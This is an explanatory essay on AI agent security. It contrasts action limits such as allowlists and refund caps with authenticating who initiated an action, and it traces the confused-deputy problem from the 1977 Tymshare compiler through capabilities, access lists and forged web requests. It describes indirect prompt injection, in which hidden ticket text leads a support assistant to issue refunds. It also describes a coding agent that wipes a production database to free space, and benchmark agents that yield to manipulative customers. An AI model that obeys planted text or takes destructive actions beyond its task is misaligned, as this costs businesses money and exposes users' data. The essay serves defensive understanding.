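# Why limiting what an AI agent may do does not settle who can make it act

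## Two questions about every action: is it allowed, and who caused it?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions outside the conversation, such as reading files, sending email or paying money. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how such a system usually works. It takes in instructions, fetches further material from other sources, processes it all, perhaps takes some action, and returns a response. Much of the security problem comes from the fetching, because whoever wrote that material gets a chance to influence the action.

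Every action starts as a tool call, which is one request by the agent to run a named tool with particular argument values, such as "refund" with an order number and a sum. Ordinary software carries out the call, so it can also refuse it. The agent's operator has two grounds for refusing. The first is that the call breaks an action limit, which is any rule about which actions the agent may take, whoever asked for them. The most common kind is an allowlist, which permits only the tools, commands, web domains or values it names. The second ground is that the wrong party caused the call. Checking this before the action happens is called authentication of the initiator, where the initiator is the party whose instruction caused the action. Even a tight allowlist usually doesn't make this second check unnecessary, because an agent can take only permitted actions and still be acting on the wrong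 party's instructions.

Authorization means deciding whether a given party may have a given action carried out. One of several definitions in NIST's *authorization* glossary entry is the process of verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". Approval in this sense depends on both the action and the party, but an allowlist of actions specifies only the action.

Logging in does not fully establish who caused an action. A password or key shows which account made a request. When an agent makes the request, the account is typically the agent's own or its user's, but the words that led to the request may have come from somebody else. Some users make the problem worse by giving agents their own credentials, which NIST's *Back to the Future* warns leaves gaps in accountability.

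### A support assistant with a $50 cap

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant. It may look up orders, send email and refund up to $50 at a time, and the shop's software blocks other tools and larger refunds. Ana, a customer, logs in and reports that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. The shop's policy covers breakage, so the assistant correctly refunds $50 on the order.

In a second version of the story, the lamp arrived intact and Ana has asked for nothing. A member of staff asks the assistant to summarise the morning's support tickets. One ticket, sent through the public contact form, contains an instruction to refund $50 on order 4417, written in text that is invisible on the staff member's screen. The assistant reads the instruction, treats it as part of the task and calls the refund tool. The tool is on the allowlist and the sum is within the cap, so the payment goes through.

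In indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the instructions come from a third party, not the user or the AI. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the attacker never deals with the model directly, and that the planted text enters the same context as the trusted instructions, where the model may mistake it for part of the task. The same paper compares the result to the confused deputy, an older term for a program that uses its own permissions to serve someone who lacks them. The scope of that term is somewhat disputed.

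People do try this outside laboratories. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found emails written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

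Planted text doesn't have to look like a command, either. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user wants a brief summary of a support ticket's status. In a comment planted on the ticket, the customer writes that a staff member has promised a full refund and a discount. If the assistant repeated this as fact, a colleague could end up paying the customer.

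Better models help against prompt injection, but they shouldn't be relied on to eliminate it. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have become less vulnerable to bare commands and that attackers have turned to social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. One such attack, which outside researchers had reported to OpenAI, worked in half of the tests with a particular user request. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so fixed systems limit how much the worker can give away.

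The shop's cap is a limit of that kind. It holds each wrongful refund to $50 but does not restrict the number of refunds, so a thousand of them could cost up to $50,000. If the shop adds a daily total of, say, $2,000, the losses can still reach $50,000 in twenty-five days, and on each of those days forty planted refunds would use up the money meant for customers like Ana. A daily total is worth having because it turns an open-ended loss into one that the shop can budget for, but it does not help the shop tell which refunds it owed.

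### Four combinations of the two controls

An operator may have either control without the other. For the support assistant, the possibilities look like this:

| | Initiator authenticated | Initiator not authenticated |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound action limit** | A verified customer can lie about a broken lamp | Hidden text can obtain $50 refunds, repeatedly |
| **No action limit** | A verified employee's loose request can end in a wiped order database | Hidden text can obtain anything the tools are able to do |

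Without either control, an attacker could use the planted ticket to request a refund of any size or the whole customer list, and only the model's judgement could prevent the agent from complying.

Authenticating whoever instructs an agent, without limiting what the agent may do, keeps strangers out but does not prevent the agent's own mistakes. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data to reach a goal and end up deleting entire datasets or codebases. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), a legitimate user asks a coding agent to deal with a storage overflow, and the agent frees the space by destroying the production database.

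The planted ticket is an example of the reverse case, where the limit is sound but nothing checks who initiated the action. This case is also the hardest of the four to notice afterwards, because the shop's log would show a permitted tool, a permitted sum and the assistant's own account, just as it would for a refund Ana had asked for.

Even when both controls are sound, an authenticated user can still ask for something harmful. Siu and colleagues distinguish this from indirect injection, because checking the source of a command does not help when the source is a genuine user. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such pressure in a simulated retail business with 33 tools. A second model played a customer who could not see the shop's policy, told a plausible story and kept adjusting it to the agent's replies. The customer always wanted something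 the policy explicitly forbade, such as a refund onto a new gift card at an outside email address without the required approval. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of these conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. When the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate errand in the same conversation, the failure rates rose to 42%, 51% and 51%.

Those are not rates of successful fraud, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also count it as a failure when an assistant resists the forbidden request but then does not complete the legitimate alternative that the customer finally accepts. The assistants also received the policy as text to interpret, which is a weaker limit than a cap in software. Adding software checks based on the policy lowered the average failure rate across six models from 39% to 31%. Such checks use the proposed arguments, the database and earlier tool results,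 so they can miss a violation that appears only in the dialogue. The $50 cap has the same limitation. If Ana lies about the lamp, the shop needs evidence about the lamp, which neither her login nor the cap provides.

### One action in two contexts

The case of the planted ticket rests on a short argument, which Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put in formal terms. They define the execution context of an agent at step t as

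C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the sequence of actions and observations so far, M_t is the agent's memory, and E_t is the state of the outside systems. S_{auth,t} is the set of sources that count as authenticated at that moment, and G is a permission graph that records which sources may access or influence which others. In the first version of the story, p is Ana's request and S_{auth,t} contains Ana. In the second, p is the staff member's request for a summary, the hidden text is in Tr_{t−1} because the agent has read it, and the ticket's author is not in S_{auth,t}. In both versions, the action a_t is to refund $50 on order 4417.

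A rule r that receives only the action and returns "allow" or "refuse" must give the same answer for both runs, because they produce the same action. Allowing it lets through the refund that the planted text caused, and refusing it denies Ana hers. Adding detail to r, such as finer distinctions between amounts or a list of order numbers, cannot help as long as the action remains its only input. To separate the runs, a rule needs an input that differs between them, such as the initiator. A damage report in the order records might also work, provided the planted text could not have put it there. Siu and colleagues conclude that security is a relation between an action and a context, not a property of the action alone.

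Such pairs appear to be common, because attacks often involve actions that a user could honestly request. In the position paper that Siu and colleagues published some months after the formal framework, one of the authors constructed a plausible legitimate request for each of the 45 injected tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that test agents against planted instructions. A transfer of $30,000 in amounts under $10,000 could be a down payment split to stay below the bank's daily limits. A changed recipient on a recurring payment could be due to a change in billing.

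Some of the pairings are a stretch, because few people have a good reason to forward a Facebook security code to an outsider. One person's search for plausible stories also doesn't show how often they occur. The formal argument requires only that they can occur, but their frequency matters for the practical decision. If honest requests for an action are very rare, the operator can forbid it outright and lose almost nothing.

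The framework requires four properties to hold together before an action counts as secure in its context:

- **Task alignment:** the agent pursues an objective that it is permitted to pursue, and has not drifted to another.
- **Action alignment:** the individual action serves that objective.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** information moves only where the permission graph allows.

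The refund in the second story fails on two of these. Refunding an order does not serve the task of summarising tickets, and the instruction came from an unauthenticated source. If the assistant had emailed Ana's address to another customer, it would also have broken data isolation.

One difficulty with how Siu and colleagues combine the four conditions is that the source condition never excludes an action by itself. Their formula treats it as met if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the user's objective. The second option is sensible, because someone who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey the oven temperature, even though the website isn't authenticated. But the formula also separately requires the action to serve the objective, and any action that meets this requirement also meets the source condition.

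In one of the earlier paper's examples, a cooking assistant asked to order ingredients picks a particular payment method because a recipe page told it to. The paper calls this a violation of source authorization, but its combined formula would allow it because task and action alignment both hold. The same problem arises in the shop if the staff member asks the assistant to settle the open refund tickets instead of summarising them. A $50 refund then serves the task, whoever planted the request, so the formula would allow it. The later position paper defines indirect injection as a violation of source authorization alone, which covers both examples. It doesn't explain how to distinguish a choice the recipe should influence, such as the oven temperature, from one it shouldn't, such as the payment method, so somebody has to decide which choices outside text may influence.

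Checking the source also requires knowing which of the many things the model read caused the action, which is harder to determine. Siu and colleagues use the name instruction attribution for a function that would take the action, the model, its memory, the prompt and the trajectory, and return whichever inputs functioned as instructions. A second function, source attribution, would then return where each of those inputs came from. For the planted refund, the first would return the hidden text and the second the public contact form.

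Nobody has a working tool that does this reliably. The paper defines both functions as ideals, specifying what information a perfect check would need without claiming that anyone can build one. It describes instruction attribution as "an open interpretability problem" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model) and says current techniques yield only coarse approximations. An operator could ask the model which instruction it followed, but the answer might be a rationalisation. The definition also simplifies by treating each input as either an instruction or not, when influence comes in degrees. If Ana asks about her lamp and a planted note also mentions a refund, there may be no clear answer to which one caused the payment.

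Recording where each piece of text came from (its provenance) is easier when ordinary software fetches the text. Booth and colleagues list the provenance of prompts and data as one subject of their planned project. A provenance record shows that a ticket arrived through the contact form, but not that the ticket caused the refund.

While attribution is in this state, action limits are of some use. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo in which a tool filter cut the success rate of attacks by 88%. The agent commits at the start to the tools its task requires, and the software disables the rest. Marking off outside text with delimiters, or repeating the user's prompt, cut the rate by 28% at most. In the shop, a tool filter would disable refunds while the assistant summarised tickets, so the planted text could not trigger one. It would not protect a staff member who asks the assistant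 to settle refund tickets, because that task needs the refund tool, which the attacker also wants to use.

### When an action limit is enough

Limiting an agent's actions is enough by itself when every permitted action is acceptable no matter who asks for it, with any permitted arguments and in any permitted sequence. The argument about the two runs does not apply then, because the action should be allowed in both.

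Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) build on nearly the same idea in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. Their simplest design is a customer service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed menu: give the customer a link to their last order, or point them to the settings page for their password or payment details. The results of these actions never return to the model. A planted instruction could at worst make the chatbot choose the wrong item. Even here, the software has to identify the customer from the login. If the model could fill in any name, the same harmless-looking action would open other people's orders.

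Many allowlists fail to meet the condition because of the arguments in their tool calls. In another design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

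Actions can also cause harm in combination. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a repository and later makes the repository public. Each step may serve the agent's task, but together they expose the file.

The support assistant is far from meeting the condition. A refund to someone with no claim loses the shop money even at $50, and the cap doesn't limit the number of refunds. An assistant that can both look up orders and send email can send Ana's address to whoever planted the request, even though each action seems harmless on its own. To meet the condition, the shop would have to remove refunds and free-form email, and let the assistant provide only links to help pages and an order status that the software shows only to the customer who placed the order. The shop could then stop worrying about who caused any particular call, but Ana would have to wait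 for a member of staff to approve her $50 refund.

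## The Tymshare compiler: the first confused deputy and the case for capabilities

The term *confused deputy* comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy says his account of it is nearly true, with only inessential details changed. He was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS used the remedy he recommends, so he was also arguing for his company's product.

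Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, the staff gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory.

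SYSX also held BILL, the billing file. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for its home directory, and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing data. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

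The licence was an action limit because it extended the compiler's write access to only one directory. The write fell within that limit, so it passed every check. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, but not whose request had led to the write. If it had judged the request by the user's own permissions, it would have refused. The planted $50 refund similarly goes through because the shop's software checks only what the assistant may do.

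### Why the obvious repairs fail

The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could instead refuse file names in SYSX. The programmers who wrote the debugging code couldn't have included that check, because the name SYSX did not exist yet, and the check would also block a user with legitimate access to a file there. Checking for BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and if the compiler checked for each one by name, somebody would have to update it whenever a new one appeared.

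The debugging code was correct when its authors wrote it. In Hardy's view, it became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its licence so that it could record statistics. To spot the danger, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right fix would not have been clear. The system's general rules for opening files also kept growing, and contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke working programs.

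Tymshare did fix the compiler by adding a system call to "switch hats", which let a program state whether it was relying on its own licence or on the authority of the user who ran it. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority, and a request for BILL would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to generalise the call and that the changes it required were scattered through the system.

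The new call at least addressed the right problem. The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. Hardy calls it a confused deputy for this reason.

### The same files with capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has its own capability to STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output, and it needs no file names.

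A user without access to BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. A user with legitimate access to another file in SYSX can pass a capability for that file, and the compiler writes its output there. A ban on the directory name would have prevented this. Capabilities also protect STAT, and Hardy reminds anyone seeking a solution without them that STAT needs protection too, since a user could just as easily have named that file.

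The compiler still has no information about who its user is. It doesn't need any, because the user's permission arrives together with the request.

### Access control lists and capabilities

Unix and Windows mostly protect files in a different way, with access control lists. Such a list belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. Many people regard lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same facts. For the Tymshare files, the facts would be roughly these:

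| | User's own file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | write | none | none |
| **Compiler, under its licence** | none | write | write |

Each column of the table is an access control list, and each row is a list of capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two are not equivalent, because the table leaves out how a program refers to the file it wants. Under access control lists, a program refers to a file by a name that carries no permission, so one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name BILL, and the compiler's licence supplied the permission to write to it.

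Miller and colleagues define seven properties that distinguish security systems, two of which bear on confused deputies. The more important is *no designation without authority*, which means that whoever can refer to a resource also has permission to use it. Access control lists cannot have this property, because they keep names and permissions apart. The other is *no ambient authority*, which means that a program must select the permission it uses for each access. Unix lacks this property, because a program that asks to open a file presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whom the program is running for. Any system with the first property also has the second, because every request has to refer to some resource, and if the reference carries the permission, making the request selects that permission.

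Removing ambient authority is not enough to prevent confused deputies. Suppose permissions work like metal keys, so that a program must pick a key for each door. A compiler could keep one key for billing and use another, supplied by the user, for debugging output. But if it tries every key on its ring until one turns, it can use its own key to open a door the user chose. Miller and colleagues therefore say only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies. They make a stronger claim about systems where references and permissions are inseparable, which is that an attacker cannot direct a deputy to a resource the attacker has no right to use.

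### Objections to the argument

Referees rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Miller (2009) linked to the rejection in a discussion of web standards and challenged opponents to cite any reply to the paper's arguments in the scientific literature. A lack of replies is weak evidence that the arguments are right, and some critics did reply later.

In *Do capabilities work?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Leichter (2015) accused the paper of choosing examples that suit capabilities. His counterexample is a file that only people working in "Area 51" may open. A system using lists can store that rule and check the current staff roster at each attempt to open the file, while a capability system would have to issue and revoke capabilities as people joined and left. Leichter also objected that the paper considers clever extensions to capabilities but none to lists.

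Frantz (2015), replying in a thread named after the paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*, said that the paper uses only the original model, without extensions, and that working systems had followed this model since the 1970s. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the Area 51 example. A small program in front of the file could check the roster on every use, much as Miller and colleagues place a forwarding object in front of a resource so that its owner can later cut off access. Leichter anticipated something like this and said the result would be pretty much equivalent to a list. Lists do seem the more natural tool for rules about a changing group of people.

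The example does not weaken the argument about the compiler, though. If the compiler is on the list for the Area 51 file, an outsider can name that file as the place for debugging output, even if the roster is up to date. Timing plays no part in Hardy's story, although Leichter describes the confused deputy as an ambiguity of timing. BILL would have been just as exposed if the permissions had stayed fixed for years.

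Gutmann (2015) complained in the same thread that one can "demolish" any myth with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice, but he didn't identify a step that fails. KeyKOS was a real system, and Hardy reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems that used access lists. But this is a vendor's report, and it doesn't show that ordinary programmers would use capabilities carefully.

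Meijer (2015) replied that lists can express rules they cannot enforce, such as "do not delegate". A person with access to a file can always fetch its contents for somebody else. After about a decade of trying to use capabilities in real systems, Meijer had come to expect that lists can enforce few useful rules that capabilities cannot express. That expectation is one practitioner's impression, but the warning about unenforceable rules is sound.

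Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), prove that capabilities stop some confused deputy attacks but not all. They agree that capabilities and access checks differ, since in their small model language access checks permit every run that capability rules permit, and some others.

Their definition compares what an attacker can achieve through the deputy with what the attacker can achieve alone. Let H_c(r) be the final content of a protected location r when the attacker supplies code c and the deputy runs as well. Let D_c(r) be the content when the attacker's code runs without the deputy. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every c and every protected r, at least one of these conditions holds:

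- H_{c′}(r) = H_c(r) for every alternative code c′, so the attacker has no control over what ends up in r.
- D_{c″}(r) = H_c(r) for some code c″, so the attacker could have written the same thing without help.

In the compiler case, both conditions fail for BILL. The user's choices change its contents, and the user could not have written to it without the compiler. Capabilities prevent this attack because the user cannot obtain a capability to write to BILL, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

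A deputy may already hold the permission it needs and always write to the same protected location, but copy the value from somewhere the attacker can write. The attacker then decides what the protected location contains without designating anything. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which hostile input to a web server alters a database. In another of their examples, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value that determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42. Capabilities prevent neither attack. They would suffice if deputies never held permissions that an attacker wanted to exploit, but special permissions are much of what makes a program a deputy, and Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

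They propose tracking provenance instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it, and refuses to write values labeled untrusted to protected locations. If the labels also cover influence through decisions, as in the case of 41 and 42, this prevents every attack that meets the definition. But it would also block honest billing, because the size of a user's program legitimately affects the charge. A programmer must therefore mark the parts of the deputy where outside influence is intended, and the guarantee does not cover those parts.

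This refutes the loose claim that capabilities eliminate confused deputies, but it is consistent with what Miller and colleagues claimed about naming a forbidden resource. Capabilities would leave the support assistant with the same gap as a tool filter, because planted text could still influence any task that needs refunds.

Some defenders of capabilities accept limits of this sort. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked colleagues in July for a proof that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that it can, because a deputy may store its capabilities under labels and let the client choose a label. Miller answered that a deputy is safe from the attack if it accepts only capabilities as designations, but called this a "severe restriction" that many normal deputies would not satisfy, even though most of them are probably safe anyway. An AI agent is close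 to Leslie's example. It selects tools, orders and recipients by writing their names, and the software around it matches those names to permissions, so text that influences the names also influences which permissions the agent uses.

### What counts as a confused deputy

Hardy describes the problem from inside the program, which holds authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart. In March 2026, Karp defined a confused deputy more briefly, as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". The definition came in a discussion that Miller (2026) began with *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a post of a chatbot's explanation of the term. Jonathan Shapiro called Karp's definition a useful start but added that the deputy also has no way to connect the resource with the particular permission it means to use.

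Shapiro's addition is needed because harmless services also use their own permissions on things that other people designate. The support assistant uses its permission to issue refunds when Ana asks for one on order 4417. Her request is acceptable because she placed the order and the shop's policy entitles her to the money, but Karp's sentence includes neither reason.

Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource for an authenticated user who lacks that permission. In their example, an employee asks to see everyone's salary, and the agent has administrative access to the personnel database. They treat indirect prompt injection as a separate attack. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition but does not require the user to be authenticated. Under its definition, a confused deputy exists whenever a user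 lacks a privilege and the deputy has it and exercises it because of the user's request.

Read literally, that condition also covers the compiler's legitimate writes to STAT. Users could not write to that file, but the compiler could, and it did so because they had asked it to compile something. Karp handles this case by saying that the code that updates STAT acts on behalf of the compiler, not the requester. The distinction is right, but it depends on the purpose of the write, which the formal condition leaves out.

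Other recent work uses the term "confused deputy" broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it when injected content manipulates an agent into using legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to any agent that acts on an unauthorised request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps Hardy's idea of a program that cannot tell which authority applies, but lists three differences for agents: a language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt; authority is spread over people, operators, other agents and services; and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call.

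The definitions give different answers for the compiler, the salary request and the planted refund:

| | User names BILL | Employee asks for salaries | Planted ticket obtains refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardy** | Yes | Yes, if the agent also carries the employee's authority | In part, since the ticket's author lends no authority |
| **Karp** | Yes | Yes | Yes, the ticket designates the order |
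| **Siu and colleagues** | Yes | Yes | No, this is indirect prompt injection |
| ***Delegation Without Trust*** | No, there is no injected content | No, for the same reason | Yes |

The choice of definition affects which remedy looks sufficient. An operator who has the salary case in mind will make the agent check the logged-in user's permissions before it acts. That check would not stop the planted refund, because the logged-in user is a staff member who may well be allowed to issue refunds. The broad definition makes clear that the two failures are related. But it can also suggest that a fix for Hardy's compiler will fix prompt injection, and the results of Rajani and colleagues give good reason to doubt that.

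### The dispute over least privilege

The chatbot's explanation recommended the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. Karp objected that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. He was equally dismissive of cleaning up inputs, since in his view people wrongly suppose that the deputy has a bug. (The chatbot had also discussed Tyler Close's argument that access control lists fail among three mutually suspicious parties, and Karp thought it did better there.)

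The Tymshare case supports part of Karp's objection. Suppose the staff had replaced the compiler's licence to write anywhere in SYSX with permission to write only to STAT, which was all it needed to record statistics. The compiler could not then have overwritten BILL, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and caused the compiler to overwrite the statistics. Removing unnecessary permissions could not have prevented this, because the compiler needed permission to write to STAT.

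Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version of the story, in which the compiler has access to BILL because it writes the billing records itself. They say that the change makes no difference to the confused deputy problem, which is true for their purpose. But it matters a lot for least privilege, which would have protected the billing data in Hardy's version but not in theirs. People who have different versions in mind could easily disagree about whether least privilege helps.

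Karp's objection is correct about the cause of the vulnerability, but permissions still matter, because losing some usage statistics is much better than losing the billing records. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues make the general point in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that least privilege limits the damage a bug or a successful attack can do. Karp edited that draft, so he presumably agrees. The shop is also better off with its $50 cap, even though the cap doesn't prevent a planted refund.

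Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents. Bucci and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike conventional software, works out how to do a task along the way, so the permissions it needs change during the task. If it has to ask for each one, its user may start approving requests without reading them and eventually grant broad access to stop the interruptions.

### What a capability does not prove

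A capability proves that its holder may use a resource, but not that the right person, or anyone at all, asked the holder to use it. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp describe capabilities as anonymous "bearer" rights, which whoever holds them can use. They accept that one old criticism of capability systems still stood when they wrote, namely that these systems do not record whom to blame for an action.

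Their remedy, a protocol called Horton, adds a record of who is responsible for each request. Suppose Alice has access to Carol's wiki page and wants Bob to have it too. Instead of sharing her own access, Alice asks Carol to create a separate access point labelled with Bob's identity and sealed so that only Bob can open it. Carol can then log what Bob does and, if he vandalises the page, cut him off without affecting Alice. If Bob is an AI agent that has read a planted ticket, the log will correctly show Bob but not the ticket.

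Someone other than the owner may also obtain the capability. Bucci and colleagues note that a bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who presents it, can leak, and that nobody knows whether language model agents can keep secrets. A thief's request with a leaked token carries the same proof of permission as the owner's.

Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, who builds on *Proof-of-Continuity*, would tie permission to the request instead of the holder. If C(q) is the set of permissions that a request q carries and C(e) is the set available to an action e that it causes, ordinary processing must satisfy

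C(e) ⊆ C(q)

When an action has several causes, it may use only the permissions that all of them carry. At Tymshare, the user's request carried no permission to write to BILL, so under this rule the write would have failed even though the compiler had permission. The planted refund would fail too, because the ticket's author had no permission to issue refunds.

The same rule would stop the compiler from writing its statistics, because users had no permission for STAT either. Gallo therefore requires any exception to be an explicit, authorised step, so somebody still has to decide when a deputy may do more than its client could. The guarantee also holds only if the system has recorded every relevant cause of the action. For the support assistant, that would require instruction attribution, which nobody can yet do reliably.

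## Requests passed through several parties: from forged web requests to chains of agents

The support assistant's problem with planted tickets has an older counterpart on the web. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so the site can recognise the account. In cross-site request forgery, a page on one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches that site's cookie, so the site acts as if the visitor had made the request.

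Suppose a member of the shop's staff has logged in to the page for issuing refunds and then opens a stranger's page in another tab. That page causes the browser to request a $50 refund on order 4417. The cookie is genuine, the staff member may issue refunds and the sum is within the cap, so the shop pays. It has authenticated the user, but the stranger initiated the request. Rajani and colleagues class this as a confused deputy attack. The deputy is the browser, which holds the staff member's cookie and uses it for whichever page causes a request. (Many browsers now withhold cookies from some requests that start on other sites, which makes the attack harder.)

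The usual fix is an anti-forgery token, a long random value that the shop ties to the login session and places in each form it serves. Browsers don't send the token automatically, as they do the cookie. The stranger's page can make the browser send a request, but it can't include the token because browsers don't let it read the shop's pages. The shop uses the cookie to identify the account and the token to check that the request came from one of its own forms.

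A correct token shows that a request came from the shop's own form, which is usually a good sign of who initiated it, but not always. In clickjacking, a hostile page displays the shop's real page invisibly and gets the visitor to click on it. The form and the token are genuine, although the visitor didn't mean to submit anything. An AI agent that operates a browser has a similar weakness. If a ticket planted by an attacker leads the agent to fill in the shop's refund form, the token will be correct even though the attacker initiated the request.

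### Close's argument about three parties

Tyler Close, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, generalized from attacks like these in *ACLs Don't* (2009), arguing that access control lists cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because "required information is not retained across message sends".

An ordinary access control list allows or refuses a request based on its sender, the resource and the operation. When only two parties are involved, the sender is also the initiator. With a third party, the initiator can be someone else, and the list does not record who it is. A refund that the staff member requests and one that the stranger's page causes have the same sender, order and operation, so the list must treat them alike, as would a rule based only on the action.

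In a discussion of web standards that December, Close (2009) supported a new way for web pages to send requests, in which the browser would add no credentials. The programmer would put the necessary permissions into each request, and each permission would name its object. A permission to delete one particular record is safe from the old attack, which becomes possible again if the permission covers whatever record the request mentions. Close's *Web-key* had already described one way to put permissions into requests, using a web address that carries its own permission.

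Jonas Sicking objected that programmers would probably send all their requests through a shared library and let the library add the security token. Close accepted that poor design could bring the problem back, and claimed only to offer a way to eliminate it. The objection also applies to agents, because the software around a model often attaches a stored credential to every tool call, whatever text led to the call.

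Close's conclusion is too strong if it covers every kind of list, because some systems keep the missing information. Java and .NET use stack inspection, which examines the chain of program functions waiting for one another to finish. *Stack Inspection* explains that the basic check requires every caller in the chain to have the permission, so untrusted code can't reach a protected resource by calling trusted code. This would have protected Tymshare's billing file. Like Gallo's rule, it would also have blocked the usage statistics unless someone made an exception.

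Stack inspection can also miss influences on an action. David Naumann and co-authors point out that code can influence a sensitive action and then finish, so it is no longer on the stack when the check runs. Nor can a check that runs only inside the shop's server detect the stranger's influence on a web request. So Close is right about lists that name only the immediate sender, and the practical question is whether a system can carry more information than that.

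### A notation for who is speaking

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for exactly this purpose. They had presented an earlier version at a conference in 1991, when the typical intermediary was a workstation asking a file server for a user's files. The logic treats users, machines, programs and cryptographic keys all as principals, and it uses a few expressions:

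- **A says s:** principal A makes the statement s, which may be a request. A machine "says" something by sending a message.
- **A controls s:** short for (A says s) ⊃ s, where ⊃ means "implies". If A says s, the server accepts s. An access control list for s is a list of such entries.
- **A ⇒ B:** A speaks for B, so whatever A says also counts as coming from B.
- **B|A:** B quoting A. (B|A) says s means that B says that A says s.
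- **B for A:** B acting on A's behalf, with evidence that A delegated to B.

In the forged web request, the shop treats any request from the staff member's browser session as the staff member's own. When the session sends "refund order 4417", the shop concludes that the staff member asked for the refund. The session is relaying an instruction from the stranger's page, but the browser doesn't send that information.

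The compiler's request can be rewritten in the same way. Let Comp be the compiler and User the person running it. The operating system at Tymshare in effect received

Comp says write(BILL)

and granted it, because the compiler's licence put Comp on the list for that file. If the compiler had reported where the request came from, the system would have received

(Comp|User) says write(BILL)

A request from Comp|User does not by itself count as a request from Comp, so the entry for Comp no longer applies. Suppose the lists for BILL and STAT each contain Comp, and the list for the user's own file contains Comp|User. The decisions are then:

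| What happens | Compiler gives only its own name | Compiler quotes the user |
|---|---|---|
| **User names BILL for debugging output** | Granted, wrongly | Refused |
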